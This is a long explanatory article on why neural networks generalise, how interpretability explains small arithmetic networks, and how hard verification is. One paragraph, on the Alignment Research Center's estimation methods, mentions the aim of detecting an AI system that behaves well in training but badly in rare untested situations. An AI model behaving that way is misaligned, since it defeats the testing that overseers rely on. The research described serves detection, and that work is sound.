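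Nagarajan and Kolter attributed the problem to uniform convergence, the requirement that measured error be close to true error for every model in the set at once. They illustrated the problem with points in 1,000 dimensions that lie on two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.1. A two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units learned to tell which sphere a point was on, and its error shrank as the training data grew. But when they moved every training point straight across to the other sphere and swapped its label, the network misclassified every point in the resulting data set.

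Points are spread evenly over both spheres, so the altered data set is as likely to occur by chance as the original. A uniform guarantee can exclude a small fraction δ of possible data sets, but it must exclude the same ones for every network, and each network has its own bad data set. At least one network is therefore still paired with a data set on which its measured error is 1, although its true error is close to 0. The bound can't be much below 1, even if H contains only networks that gradient descent finds and that all generalise well.

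Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that trained networks have boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have tiny kinks around the training points. If so, new points almost never land in the kinks, while every point in the altered data set does. They proved a similar result for a linear classifier, in which part of the weights encodes the useful signal and the rest encodes noise from the training set. Their results don't cover training with explicit regularisation. They note that deleting the noisy part of the linear classifier leaves a model with a small error and a good bound, although that doesn't explain why the original generalises.

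### Counting bits instead of weights

Compression bounds use such simplified copies. The simple guarantee treats all models in H alike, but one can instead give each model h a weight P(h) before seeing the data, with the weights adding up to at most 1, and replace ln|H| with ln(1/P(h)). If h's description is L bits long and P(h) = 2^(−L), this term is about 0.69L. The guarantee then depends on the description length of the model that training produced instead of the size of H.

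Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, explains how to calculate the bound. A researcher trains a network by any method, compresses it, measures the compressed network's training error and file size, and puts both into the formula, with a small correction for marking where the file ends. Ideally, the file's length would equal the Kolmogorov complexity, but any file that reproduces the network gives a valid bound.

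These bounds can distinguish networks trained on true labels from those trained on random ones. Labelling 50,000 images at random from ten classes produces about 166,000 bits of information. Anyone with the images and a network that fits these labels can recover them, so a code fixed in advance is very unlikely to describe the network in noticeably fewer bits. The bound is already vacuous at 144,000 bits. This minimum length does not apply to a network trained on true labels, so its description can be short enough for the bound to be informative.

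According to *Bound to Disagree* (2026), the approach developed from 2018 onwards, and a 2022 version by Lotfi and colleagues restricted training to a small subspace of the possible weights and rounded the result. Wilson reports that, for a network with millions of weights, this version guaranteed an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 with at least 95% probability.

PAC-Bayes bounds can save further bits when many settings near the trained weights work equally well, because the description needs to specify only the region that contains them, not the exact setting that training found. Nagarajan and Kolter showed that PAC-Bayes bounds, too, are nearly vacuous for the original networks in their examples. The successful bounds avoid this because they apply to compressed or otherwise modified networks, and the modification may remove the kinks.

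### Guarantees for language models

For language models, the relevant quantity is the length of the description per token of training text. Developers who want the lowest loss for a given amount of computing power train on about 20 tokens per weight, so storing each weight in 4 bits takes a fifth of a bit per token. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) derived guarantees this way in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*. They found that the guarantees improve as models get larger, because the ratio of weights to tokens stays about the same while the loss varies less from token to token and rounding the weights raises the loss by less.

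*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with instructions for repeating its training rather than with its weights. A "student" model generates many candidate batches of text. A "teacher" model, which trains on real text, determines which batch the student trains on next, and the researchers record only the number of that batch. Anyone with the student's initial weights, the random seed and the list of numbers can rebuild the student exactly. If the teacher's and student's predictions are nearly the same, each number takes few bits, because one of the first candidates is usually suitable.

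The resulting descriptions take about one bit per weight, or a twentieth of a bit per token. The number of bits per weight falls as models grow, so the guaranteed maximum gap between training and test loss would shrink to zero if the trend continued. Larger models also needed fewer bits in total to reach the same loss. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the guarantee was best after about one pass and then got worse, as expected if the model was starting to memorise. The guarantee covers only the student, but the student's loss stays close to the teacher's.

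Fine-tuned models can have even shorter descriptions, because only the change from the base model needs describing. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained a public model with 4 billion weights on tasks with automatically checkable answers, in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They then trained a much smaller update to imitate the tuned model and rounded the update's numbers to five levels. This made the update about 15,000 times more compressible and kept 84% to 97% of the tuned model's accuracy. The guaranteed accuracy was within 6% to 11% of the measured accuracy and beat the base model's accuracy by 9% to 51%.

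This result probably comes closest to a guarantee a developer could use, but it has strict conditions. The base model must not depend on the training problems, which is hard to check when both are public. The new problems must also come from the same source as the training problems. Zhu and colleagues say the bounds fail if the source changes, unless labelled examples from the new source are available. They also say nobody has shown that much larger models can be compressed in this way without losing accuracy.

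### Singular learning theory

Another way to correct the count of weights looks at the shape of the loss. Classical Bayesian statistics compares regions of possible weights by the quantity

n·L + (d/2)·ln n,

where n is the number of examples, L the lowest loss per example in the region and d the number of weights. The region with the lowest total receives most of the probability. The same theory predicts that the loss on new data will exceed the lowest achievable loss by about d/(2n). For a million weights and 50,000 examples that excess is 10, which is as unhelpful as the bound of 10.5.

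The derivation assumes that changing any weight from its best value raises the loss, which isn't true of neural networks. The output of the two-layer linear network in the previous section depends only on w1·w2, so doubling w1 and halving w2 leaves the output unchanged. Singular learning theory measures this freedom, called degeneracy, with a number λ, the learning coefficient. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) explains λ using the volume of weight space where the loss is within ε of its minimum. This volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε gets smaller.

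If the loss is w², these weights lie in an interval of length 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. With d weights that each behave like this, λ is d/2, the classical value. If the loss is w⁴, which is flatter at the bottom, λ is only 1/4. The two-layer linear network has a whole curve of best settings and λ = 1/2, although it has two weights. In general, λ is at most half the number of weights, and the corrected formula is

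n·L + λ·ln n.

Suppose one region has a loss of 0.11 and λ = 10, and another has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 100. With 50,000 examples the totals are about 5,608 and 6,082, so the theory favours the simpler region despite its higher loss. With 200,000 examples they are about 22,122 and 21,221, so it favours the more accurate region. The totals are equal at about 104,000 examples. The theory therefore implies a preference for simple solutions that weakens as the number of examples grows. The predicted excess loss on new data becomes λ/n, so a million-weight network with λ = 1,000 and 50,000 examples would have an excess of 0.02 instead of 10.

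The formulas apply to large amounts of data and an idealised learner that weighs up all possible settings, whereas gradient descent follows a single path. Hoogland acknowledges this gap and treats the theory as a source of predictions to test on real networks. Some evidence of degeneracy comes from a cruder measure, effective dimensionality, which counts the directions in which the loss curves steeply. Wilson measured it for an image network, ResNet-18, at increasing widths. It rose until the network could just fit its training data, then fell along with the loss on new images. The widest networks therefore had more weights but fewer directions that the data constrained. This supports the general idea but does not test the formula with λ, because curvature alone cannot distinguish a w⁴ valley from a completely flat one.

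### Whether simplicity explains generalisation

Wilson uses results like these to argue that nothing about generalisation in deep learning requires a new theory. He gives the example of a polynomial with powers up to x^150 and a penalty that is larger for higher powers. Given data with a simple pattern, it fits a simple curve, because the penalty discourages high powers. Given pure noise, it uses the high powers and fits every point. The networks of Zhang and colleagues behave in the same way, yet polynomials are not considered mysterious. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias, since the method favours simple solutions without ruling out any others. He also points out that the theorems behind compression bounds are decades old. However, he considers it an open question why larger networks are more strongly biased towards compressible solutions, and he regards networks' ability to learn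 their own features as distinctive.

Sterkenburg and colleagues accept the theorems but deny that they explain why networks generalise. The classical results link generalisation to having a small set of models, whatever the data are like. They know of no comparable theorem about the simplicity of a single model. A network with a short description in one code could have a long one in another. A compression bound is valid for any code fixed in advance, but it is small only if the models that fit the data have short descriptions in that code, which depends on the data.

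The bounds are still valid guarantees despite the objection. Someone with a short file and a low training error can rely on the result without knowing why the file is short. But an explanation of why networks generalise on photographs has to include facts about photographs.

### No guarantee for arbitrary data

The two-unit network introduced at the start shows why some assumption about the data is unavoidable. If its training set lacks the input (1,1), two rules fit the remaining three cases, one with output 0 on (1,1) and one with output 1. If both rules are equally likely, every learning method has an even chance of being wrong on (1,1). More generally, if all possible yes-or-no labellings of a set of inputs are equally likely, the labels in the training set carry no information about the others, and no method does better than guessing on inputs it hasn't seen. This is a simple form of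 the no-free-lunch theorem.

The theorem doesn't contradict the guarantees, because the guarantees limit only the gap between training error and true error, not the errors themselves. On random labels, a network with a 2,000-bit description would have high training error and high true error. A network with a short description can have low training error only if the data contain regularities that the description captures.

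### What is known about natural data

Simon and colleagues list several regularities that different kinds of data share. In many images and sounds, the strength of variation follows a power law in how fine it is. A few components from a large set are often enough to describe a particular image or sound, and there is structure at many scales. Word frequencies follow Zipf's law in many languages. Researchers model text and images as hierarchies, in which small parts make up larger ones. These regularities help explain how one training method can succeed on such different data, but they fall well short of a mathematical description of a photograph or a paragraph.

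Qiu and colleagues used their compression method to compare how much a model can learn from different kinds of data. They trained models on 5 billion tokens of each kind and measured the length of the resulting descriptions. The models learned very little from random strings and endlessly repeating strings, much more from images, and the most from text. The images were less predictable than the text, but much of that unpredictability was noise.

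Why natural data have learnable structure is partly a philosophical question. Sterkenburg and colleagues find it too strong to answer that the world itself is simple. That answer also cannot explain the success of machine learning if it is inferred from that success. They also consider whether people create some of the simplicity when they select, standardise and label data. This seems plausible for curated photographs, but less so for internet text collected with little selection, so the explanation may differ between domains.

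### Whether a theory of data should come first

Hoogland argues that data deserve the most attention. Training one architecture on different data sets produces completely different models, whereas different architectures trained on the same data often develop very similar internal representations. He adds that the methods for making AI systems behave well are mostly ordinary training methods with different data, so controlling a system largely means choosing its training data.

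Some evidence supports the second part of his comparison. Simon and colleagues describe image generators with different architectures that produce nearly identical pictures from the same random starting noise. They also cite evidence that the representations of language and vision models grow more alike as the models improve, although recent work shows that this depends heavily on the measure of similarity.

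Experiments by Zhang and colleagues are evidence against this view. Without regularisation, the Inception network and a plain fully connected network with slightly more weights both fitted all the true labels in the CIFAR-10 training set. The Inception network then classified 85.75% of the test images correctly and the plain one 52.39%. The data were the same, so the difference came from the architecture and how it trains. Hoogland does require a suitable architecture and optimiser, but a gap of 33 percentage points suggests that a large part of explaining generalisation is explaining what makes them suitable. The no-free-lunch theorem supports the same conclusion. A learner generalises only if its inductive bias matches the regularities in the data, so a lookup table that only stores its examples will fail on new ones however regular the data are.

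Simon and colleagues therefore want a theory of data and a theory of learning together. Cagnetta and colleagues provide a small example, deriving scaling exponents from measured properties of text and an assumption about how networks learn. Simon and colleagues suspect that networks often learn from a small set of statistics of their data. Nobody yet knows in general which statistics these are, or whether they differ across models and stages of training.

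## Explaining what a trained network computes

A generalisation bound puts an upper limit on how many new cases a network gets wrong, but it doesn't describe how the network reaches its answers. In mechanistic interpretability, an explanation is a description that is much shorter than the list of weights and lets someone derive the network's behaviour. Researchers have come closest to a complete explanation for small networks that do a single arithmetic task.

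### Addition on a circle

The best-understood case is a transformer that adds two numbers and keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number P. Clocks do this with P = 12, so five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues used P = 113, which gives 12,769 possible pairs of inputs. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs, and it learned to answer almost all of the others correctly.

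The network places each number on a circle, like the hours on a clock face, and adds by rotating. Let w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. The number a becomes the point with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). The network combines the points for a and b according to two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

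It then gives each possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

This score reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right remainder, but on a single circle the closest wrong answer scores 0.998. The trained network adds up the scores from five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A wrong answer that scores close to 1 on one circle usually scores much lower on some of the others. If all five circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6.

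Nanda and colleagues found the circles with a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. The weights that encode the input numbers contained only six waves of noticeable size, and later parts of the network relied on five of them. A weighted sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's 1.4 million output scores. To test this account, the researchers replaced the network's scores with that sum, and the loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably. Removing everything else lowered it by 70%, so whatever the explanation leaves out was making the network's output slightly worse.

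The account also helps explain grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but starts to generalise only much later. Here the delay was about 10,000 passes through the training data. Nanda and colleagues tracked how well the network did during training using only the five frequencies. The circuit, the part of the network that does the addition, formed gradually between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while the loss on new pairs hardly changed. The sudden improvement came afterwards, when weight decay (a training rule that shrinks weights) removed the memorised answers. From the loss curve alone, the network would have seemed to learn addition all at once.

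### Other runs and other algorithms

Nanda and colleagues reported broadly similar results for other primes and depths. But Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that small changes to the design or the starting weights could produce a different algorithm. They used P = 59 and varied how freely the network's attention, the mechanism that moves information between input positions, could depend on the input. With attention held constant, the network can only average the points for a and b before its ReLU units act. The midpoint is

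cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The midpoint's direction from the centre of the disc depends on the sum of the two numbers, and its distance from the centre depends on their difference. Zhong and colleagues called this algorithm Pizza and the original algorithm Clock. They chose the name Pizza because the answer depends on which slice of the disc contains the midpoint. Clock requires multiplication, whereas Pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily.

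Pizza works poorly when a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is near the centre, where the slices meet. When the researchers left a Pizza network only one of its circles, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely for certain differences between a and b. With three circles, which fail on different inputs, accuracy was 91.4%. On a single circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the outputs, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

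Some networks contained both algorithms, and many seemed to contain neither. Only 34% of the successful one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, as did 6% to 12% of the deeper ones. The test for a circle was strict, so it may have missed some imperfect circles. But other networks arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not explain.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the networks differ only in the details. They compare the shared strategy to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 on division by 7 and remainder 10 on division by 13 is 10. In the networks, each neuron responds to numbers that lie close together on its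 own circle, which loosely correspond to numbers with the same remainder. The output layer picks the answer that fits all the circles. The theory predicts that the number of circles grows only with the logarithm of P, and this prediction fitted Clock networks, Pizza networks and simpler networks without attention. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) supports this view with a proof that Pizza's disc is a flattened version of a surface found in other networks.

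The distinction between Clock and Pizza is still useful, because two programs can share a strategy but fail on different inputs. Only the detailed description predicts that a Pizza circle will fail on opposite numbers, so whether two networks run "the same algorithm" depends on what someone wants to predict.

The early accounts also had a gap in the middle. They established what goes into the 512 ReLU units and what comes out, but not how the units turn one into the other. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked this out for Pizza networks. Each unit has its own angle φ, and apart from a factor that depends on a − b, it adds to the score of answer c an amount proportional to

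ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ).

The angles are spread roughly evenly around the circle, so adding up the units approximates the area under a curve with thin rectangles. The exact area is ⅔·cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the required score. Yip and colleagues also found a weaker set of waves at double the main frequency that compensates for Pizza's weakness on opposite numbers. Because of these waves, the complete outputs of their main network fit the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula. In 100 of 151 networks, every unit had the same main frequency in its input and output weights.

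He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, give what they call a "full mechanistic interpretation" of a simpler network, with two layers and no attention. They also explain where the circles come from. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies. The frequency that is largest and best aligned between the neuron's input and output weights grows exponentially faster than the others, until only it remains. Their analysis mostly replaces ReLU with squaring, which is easier to handle. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same single-frequency pattern for a network that adds pairs of numbers, taking a separate remainder for each member of the pair. Three years of work by several groups produced a nearly complete account of very small networks on one family of tasks.

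### Turning an explanation into a proof

Replacing part of a network with a formula tests the formula only on the inputs someone tries, so a proof is a stricter test. In the number-picking experiment described earlier, Gross and colleagues guaranteed 95.3% accuracy with one proof and 70% with a shorter one.

For each proof, they wrote a program that reads a network's weights and produces a number. They proved once, for every network with the same architecture, that this number can't exceed the network's true accuracy. The length of the proof is essentially the number of arithmetic steps the program takes.

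The 95.3% proof relies on how attention mixes information. If the network is right on every sequence that contains only the largest number, the last number and at most one other value, it is also right on the sequences that mix those values. The number of cases the program has to check is therefore proportional to 64³ instead of 64⁴. The shorter proofs check even fewer cases, so they rely on the explanation that attention increases with the size of a number. In the table of attention strengths, this pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next. The program splits the table into the pattern and a small remainder, and assumes that the remainder causes as much error as it could.

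Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies of this kind. The guarantees depended heavily on how each strategy handled the unexplained parts. Separating out the average of a varying quantity before taking the worst case raised one guarantee from 35% to 70% with about the same amount of computation. Networks in which the main pattern was more dominant tended to get better guarantees from the same type of proof. This suggests that the guarantee measures how faithful an explanation is, not just how skilled the proof's writer was.

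The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. Suppose 10,000 small irregularities each shift a score by 0.001, up or down. If the directions are effectively random, the total shift is typically about 0.1. If they are all the same, it is 10, and a proof that can't rule this out has to allow for it. The attention table is a product of several weight matrices, each consisting of a simple pattern and a small remainder. When Gross and colleagues simplified the matrices separately, the allowance for the combined remainders was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They could avoid this by multiplying the matrices out, but that takes more steps and explains nothing. They suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors cancel. If so, some facts about a network's reliability have no compact proof, however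 well people understand its algorithm.

Researchers have since applied compact proofs to networks with ReLU layers, with mixed results. Yip and colleagues used their rectangles to bound the error of the ReLU layer without running it on every input. The bounds were 48% to 70% of the quantity being computed, while the true errors were 3% to 5%. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that combine rearrangements of five objects. Two earlier teams had proposed conflicting explanations of how networks do this task. Using their own explanation, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues proved at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, three times faster than checking every input. The earlier explanations on their own gave no useful guarantee. Compact proofs can therefore distinguish a better explanation from a worse one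 even when both look plausible.

### Estimates that are not proofs

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that funded the work of Gross and colleagues, is now pursuing methods that give up the guarantee. In the example with 10,000 irregularities, it would estimate a shift of about 0.1 and revise the estimate if someone found a reason for the irregularities to line up. The researchers call this heuristic reasoning. They assume that quantities are unrelated until there is evidence otherwise, so their estimates can be wrong, but they don't need to explain every cancellation.

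Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, applied this to finding the average output of a particular multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. The network's weights are given, and its inputs are drawn at random from a normal distribution (the bell curve). The usual method is to run the network on many inputs and average the outputs. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so one more decimal place of accuracy takes a hundred times as many runs.

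The alternative calculates the average output from the weights, without running the network. The total entering a first-layer unit is a weighted sum of normally distributed inputs, so it also follows a bell curve, with a spread σ that depends only on the weights. The average of ReLU over such a curve is exactly σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. The total entering a second-layer unit is a sum of many first-layer outputs, so it approximately follows a bell curve. The algorithm calculates each layer's averages and spreads from those of the previous layer until it reaches the output. For more accuracy, it also tracks cumulants, which are numbers that describe a distribution. The first two orders give the averages, the spreads and how pairs of units vary together, and the higher orders measure departures from the bell curve.

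Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks with a fixed number of layers, the best version of the method is faster than sampling by a factor equal to the width. The proof assumes that the required error is small and that the nonlinear function is a polynomial. In their tests on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has tuned the code to the hardware.

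The method has a larger advantage for rare events. A sample of N inputs is almost useless for estimating the chance of something that happens much less often than once in N. With similar computing power, the method sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times lower than 1/N with an error of under 30%. This result matters most for the organisation's purpose, which is to detect an AI system that behaves well on every training input but would behave badly in some rare situation that testing may never produce.

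This works only for networks with random weights. In a trained network, particular departures from the bell curve can become important, and the algorithm would have to identify which ones to track. The Alignment Research Center compares its result to the first step of a proof by induction, since every network starts out random. The next step, which it expects to be much harder, would be to update the estimate each time training changes the weights. The center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* adds that the method will also have to handle real inputs, such as messages to ChatGPT, which no formula describes. Very deep networks are another open problem.

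The broader conjecture, called the matching sampling principle, is that whenever random sampling can estimate some quantity, a method that uses the network's structure can do at least as well. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this research, proposes the principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* credits this more concrete goal with most of the organisation's progress in 2025. A contest also offers prizes for estimating the average outputs of random networks within a strict computing limit. The blogger jamesrahenry, in *predicting a network without running*, puts the total prize money at more than $150,000.

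So far, compact proofs can use a known algorithm but don't work well when there is noise. Heuristic estimates handle noise well in random networks, but those networks contain no learned algorithm, so this success is not evidence that the estimates can handle one.

### How much of a large model current methods explain

Even ordinary addition in a language model is less tidy than remainders in a small transformer. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, studied Gemma-2-2b, which has 2 billion weights and more than 79,000 connections between its components. He sorted addition problems into 64 types by the number of digits in each number, and measured how much each connection mattered for each type. The results fell into roughly five families, including one for problems with a longer first number and another for problems with a longer second number. Swapping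 the two lengths could change the model's accuracy by more than 20%, although order doesn't affect a sum.

The number of families depends on how similar two sets of measurements must be to count as the same. With a loose threshold, Sun found one family, and with the strictest, each type of problem formed its own family. The model may therefore have no single addition algorithm to describe. Finding the exact smallest circuit behind a behaviour is also computationally intractable, so researchers use approximations, whose results can change with the settings.

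Most work on large models starts with features, the properties of the input that a network represents and uses. A sparse dictionary is a long list of directions in the space of internal activity, each of which ideally stands for one feature. Researchers use it to describe the activity at any moment as a sum of a few entries plus an error. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) built dictionaries of up to 34 million entries for one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active at a time, and the dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in the activity.

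The activity that a dictionary fails to capture affects the model's performance, unlike the leftover activity in the modular addition network. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues replaced activity inside GPT-4 with the reconstruction from a dictionary of 16 million entries. GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. A dictionary also describes only the states between computational steps. Yip and colleagues point out that compressing the steps themselves, especially the nonlinear layers, remains an open problem, and that unexplained layers leave room for behaviour the explanation doesn't cover.

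Circuit tracing tries to recover the steps of a model's computation. It replaces the model's nonlinear layers with a more readable substitute and follows how features influence one another on one particular prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the rough size of the answer while another computed its last digit, 5, by adding modulo ten. The researchers judged that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and said that even these accounts captured only a small part of what the model was doing. Nobody has a test for such accounts that is as strict as a compact proof.

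### Full accounts or useful parts

Researchers are divided over these figures. Neel Nanda, who led the modular addition work, now runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he and his colleagues said they had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They found progress towards that goal disappointing and argued that researchers should start from a practical problem, choose a task that measures success on it, and try the simplest method first. Earlier that year, the team found that sparse dictionaries did worse than a linear probe at detecting harmful requests of an unfamiliar kind. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained directly on a model's internal activity, and it explains very little about how the model works.

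Leo Gao of OpenAI, who led the GPT-4 dictionary work, defended the original goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argues that people who understand a mechanism can predict what it will do in new situations, while a method that merely works on today's tests may stop working without warning. He also thinks researchers can measure progress towards this goal by how small a circuit is and how well it reproduces the model's behaviour, and he cites networks trained to be sparse as a recent advance. Yip and colleagues add that an explanation with large gaps can't support worst-case guarantees and is a poor basis for noticing when a model is doing something unusual.

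The pragmatic approach has the better record on large models, because a probe that catches harmful requests is useful now, while covering a quarter of prompts falls well short of full coverage. But it requires researchers to know what to test for. Measuring success on a task takes examples of the behaviour, and there may be none if the behaviour is very rare or the model conceals it. The case for a full account is strongest for such behaviours, but current methods are very far from providing one. Nanda and colleagues warned in 2023 that even their one-layer network had taken a great deal of manual work, and that larger models would need automated methods.

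The Alignment Research Center's programme takes a third position. Like Gao's, it aims to cover everything a model might do, but it doesn't require people to understand the result. If it succeeded with trained networks, people could learn how likely a model is to do something dangerous without learning how the model works.

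## How hard it is to compute answers about a model

Someone who has all of a network's weights and a correct account of its algorithm may still be unable to answer a question about it, because the calculation would take too long. Computational complexity theory classifies problems by how quickly the work needed to solve them grows with their size. Its results hold for any method that runs on an ordinary computer, including methods an AI system might devise. Researchers can also use these results to compare neural networks with other kinds of model, some of which are hard to analyse despite their reputation for simplicity.

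### One question in several versions

Suppose a bank's model uses a list of yes-or-no facts about an applicant to decide whether to approve a loan. The applicant could ask which of these facts are enough to guarantee the decision, whatever the others are. Researchers call such a set of facts a sufficient reason.

The question is easy if the model is linear. Suppose it approves an applicant whenever 3a + 2b + c + d is at least 3, where each letter is 1 if a fact is true and 0 if it is false. If all four facts are true, holding a at 1 guarantees approval, because the total is at least 3 even if the others become 0. Holding only b at 1 doesn't guarantee approval, but holding both b and c at 1 does. An algorithm can check any other set by giving each remaining fact the value that lowers the total most, then checking whether the total is still at least 3. The work grows in proportion to the number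 of facts. Problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time make up the class P, and these are the tractable problems.

In a more complicated model, the most damaging value of one fact can depend on the others, so the shortcut fails. Trying every combination of 100 free facts would take 2^100 runs of the model, or about 10^30. If the fixed facts don't guarantee the decision, a single counterexample proves that they don't, and anyone can check it by running the model once. The question of whether they guarantee it is therefore in coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have quickly checkable proofs. "Could changing at most three facts reverse the decision?" is in NP, the class whose "yes" answers have such proofs, because the changed application is the proof.

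An NP-complete problem is in NP and is at least as hard as every other problem in NP, so a fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP. Similarly, a coNP-complete problem is in coNP and is at least as hard as every other problem in coNP. Under the standard assumption that P and NP are different, no algorithm can solve every case of an NP-complete or coNP-complete problem quickly. Hardness results about models depend on that assumption or a similar one.

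Finding a small sufficient reason is even harder. Just checking a claim that five particular facts guarantee a refusal is a coNP problem. Searching for such a set of facts means asking whether something exists that works in every case, and problems of this form belong to the class Σ₂ᴾ ("sigma-two-P").

In the last version, we fix certain facts and count the settings of the others that leave the decision unchanged. Counting problems of this type form the class #P ("sharp-P"). An exact count also settles whether the fixed facts guarantee the decision, so counting is at least as hard as checking, and it can be much harder. For a linear model, checking takes one sum but counting is #P-complete.

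But estimating the proportion is easy. By Hoeffding's inequality, 20,000 random settings are enough to get within one percentage point with more than 95% confidence, no matter how complicated the model is. An estimate can't guarantee that there are no exceptions, because the sample may miss the only one.

### Searching the on/off patterns

Verification is the same problem with ranges in place of fixed facts. An example is checking whether a network's answer always stays the same when every pixel of a photograph may vary by a tiny amount.

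For each on/off pattern of its units, a ReLU network is a linear formula, and the inputs that produce that pattern are those that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Linear programming, a standard polynomial-time method, can then find the largest output among those inputs. Verifying the network therefore means searching the patterns, which is hard only because there are so many of them.

Verifiers try to rule out most patterns without checking each one. For example, suppose we want to prove that the two-unit network from the start, ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), never outputs more than 1 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The sum of the inputs lies between 0 and 2, so the first unit outputs between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1. The network's output therefore can't exceed 2. This bound is too weak to prove the claim, because the calculation treats the units as if they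 could vary independently.

The next step is to split the problem into two cases. If the second unit is off, s is at most 1 and the output is s. If it is on, s is at least 1 and the output is 2 − s. The output is at most 1 in both cases, which completes the proof.

This procedure is called branch and bound. The first unit didn't need a split because it can never turn off for these inputs. When the input range is narrower, more units are known in advance to stay on or stay off, so fewer need splitting. With inputs between 0 and 0.4, the second unit could never turn on, and no split would be needed. In the worst case, though, every split doubles the number of cases.

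### Why verification is NP-complete

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that searching for a violation is NP-complete. The proof turns logical formulas from 3-SAT, a well-known NP-complete problem, into ReLU networks. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all.

If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 when that clause is broken and 0 otherwise. Adding up one such unit per clause gives a total that is zero only if every clause holds. A network's inputs can also be fractions, so the construction needs a second total to rule them out. This total adds up x − ReLU(2x − 1) for every input x between 0 and 1, an expression that is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The formula has a solution exactly when some choice of inputs makes both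 totals zero.

A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and so every problem in NP. Deciding whether a violation exists is itself in NP, because linear programming can quickly check whether a given pattern contains one. Proving that no violation exists is the corresponding coNP problem.

One hidden layer is enough for this construction, so the problem is hard even for shallow networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 networks built in much this way from random formulas. The competition uses them to look for bugs in verifiers, because the right answers are known in advance.

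### What verifiers can handle

The networks in the 2026 competition ranged from about 100 weights to 138 million. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track within the time limits, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its two developers built it in two months by directing an AI coding agent.

Some of the progress has been large. One set of 186 questions is about 45 networks of 300 units each that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. When researchers first posed these questions, answering one took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 with a limit of about two minutes per question. On image networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million weights, the tool α,β-CROWN settled 160 of 200 questions.

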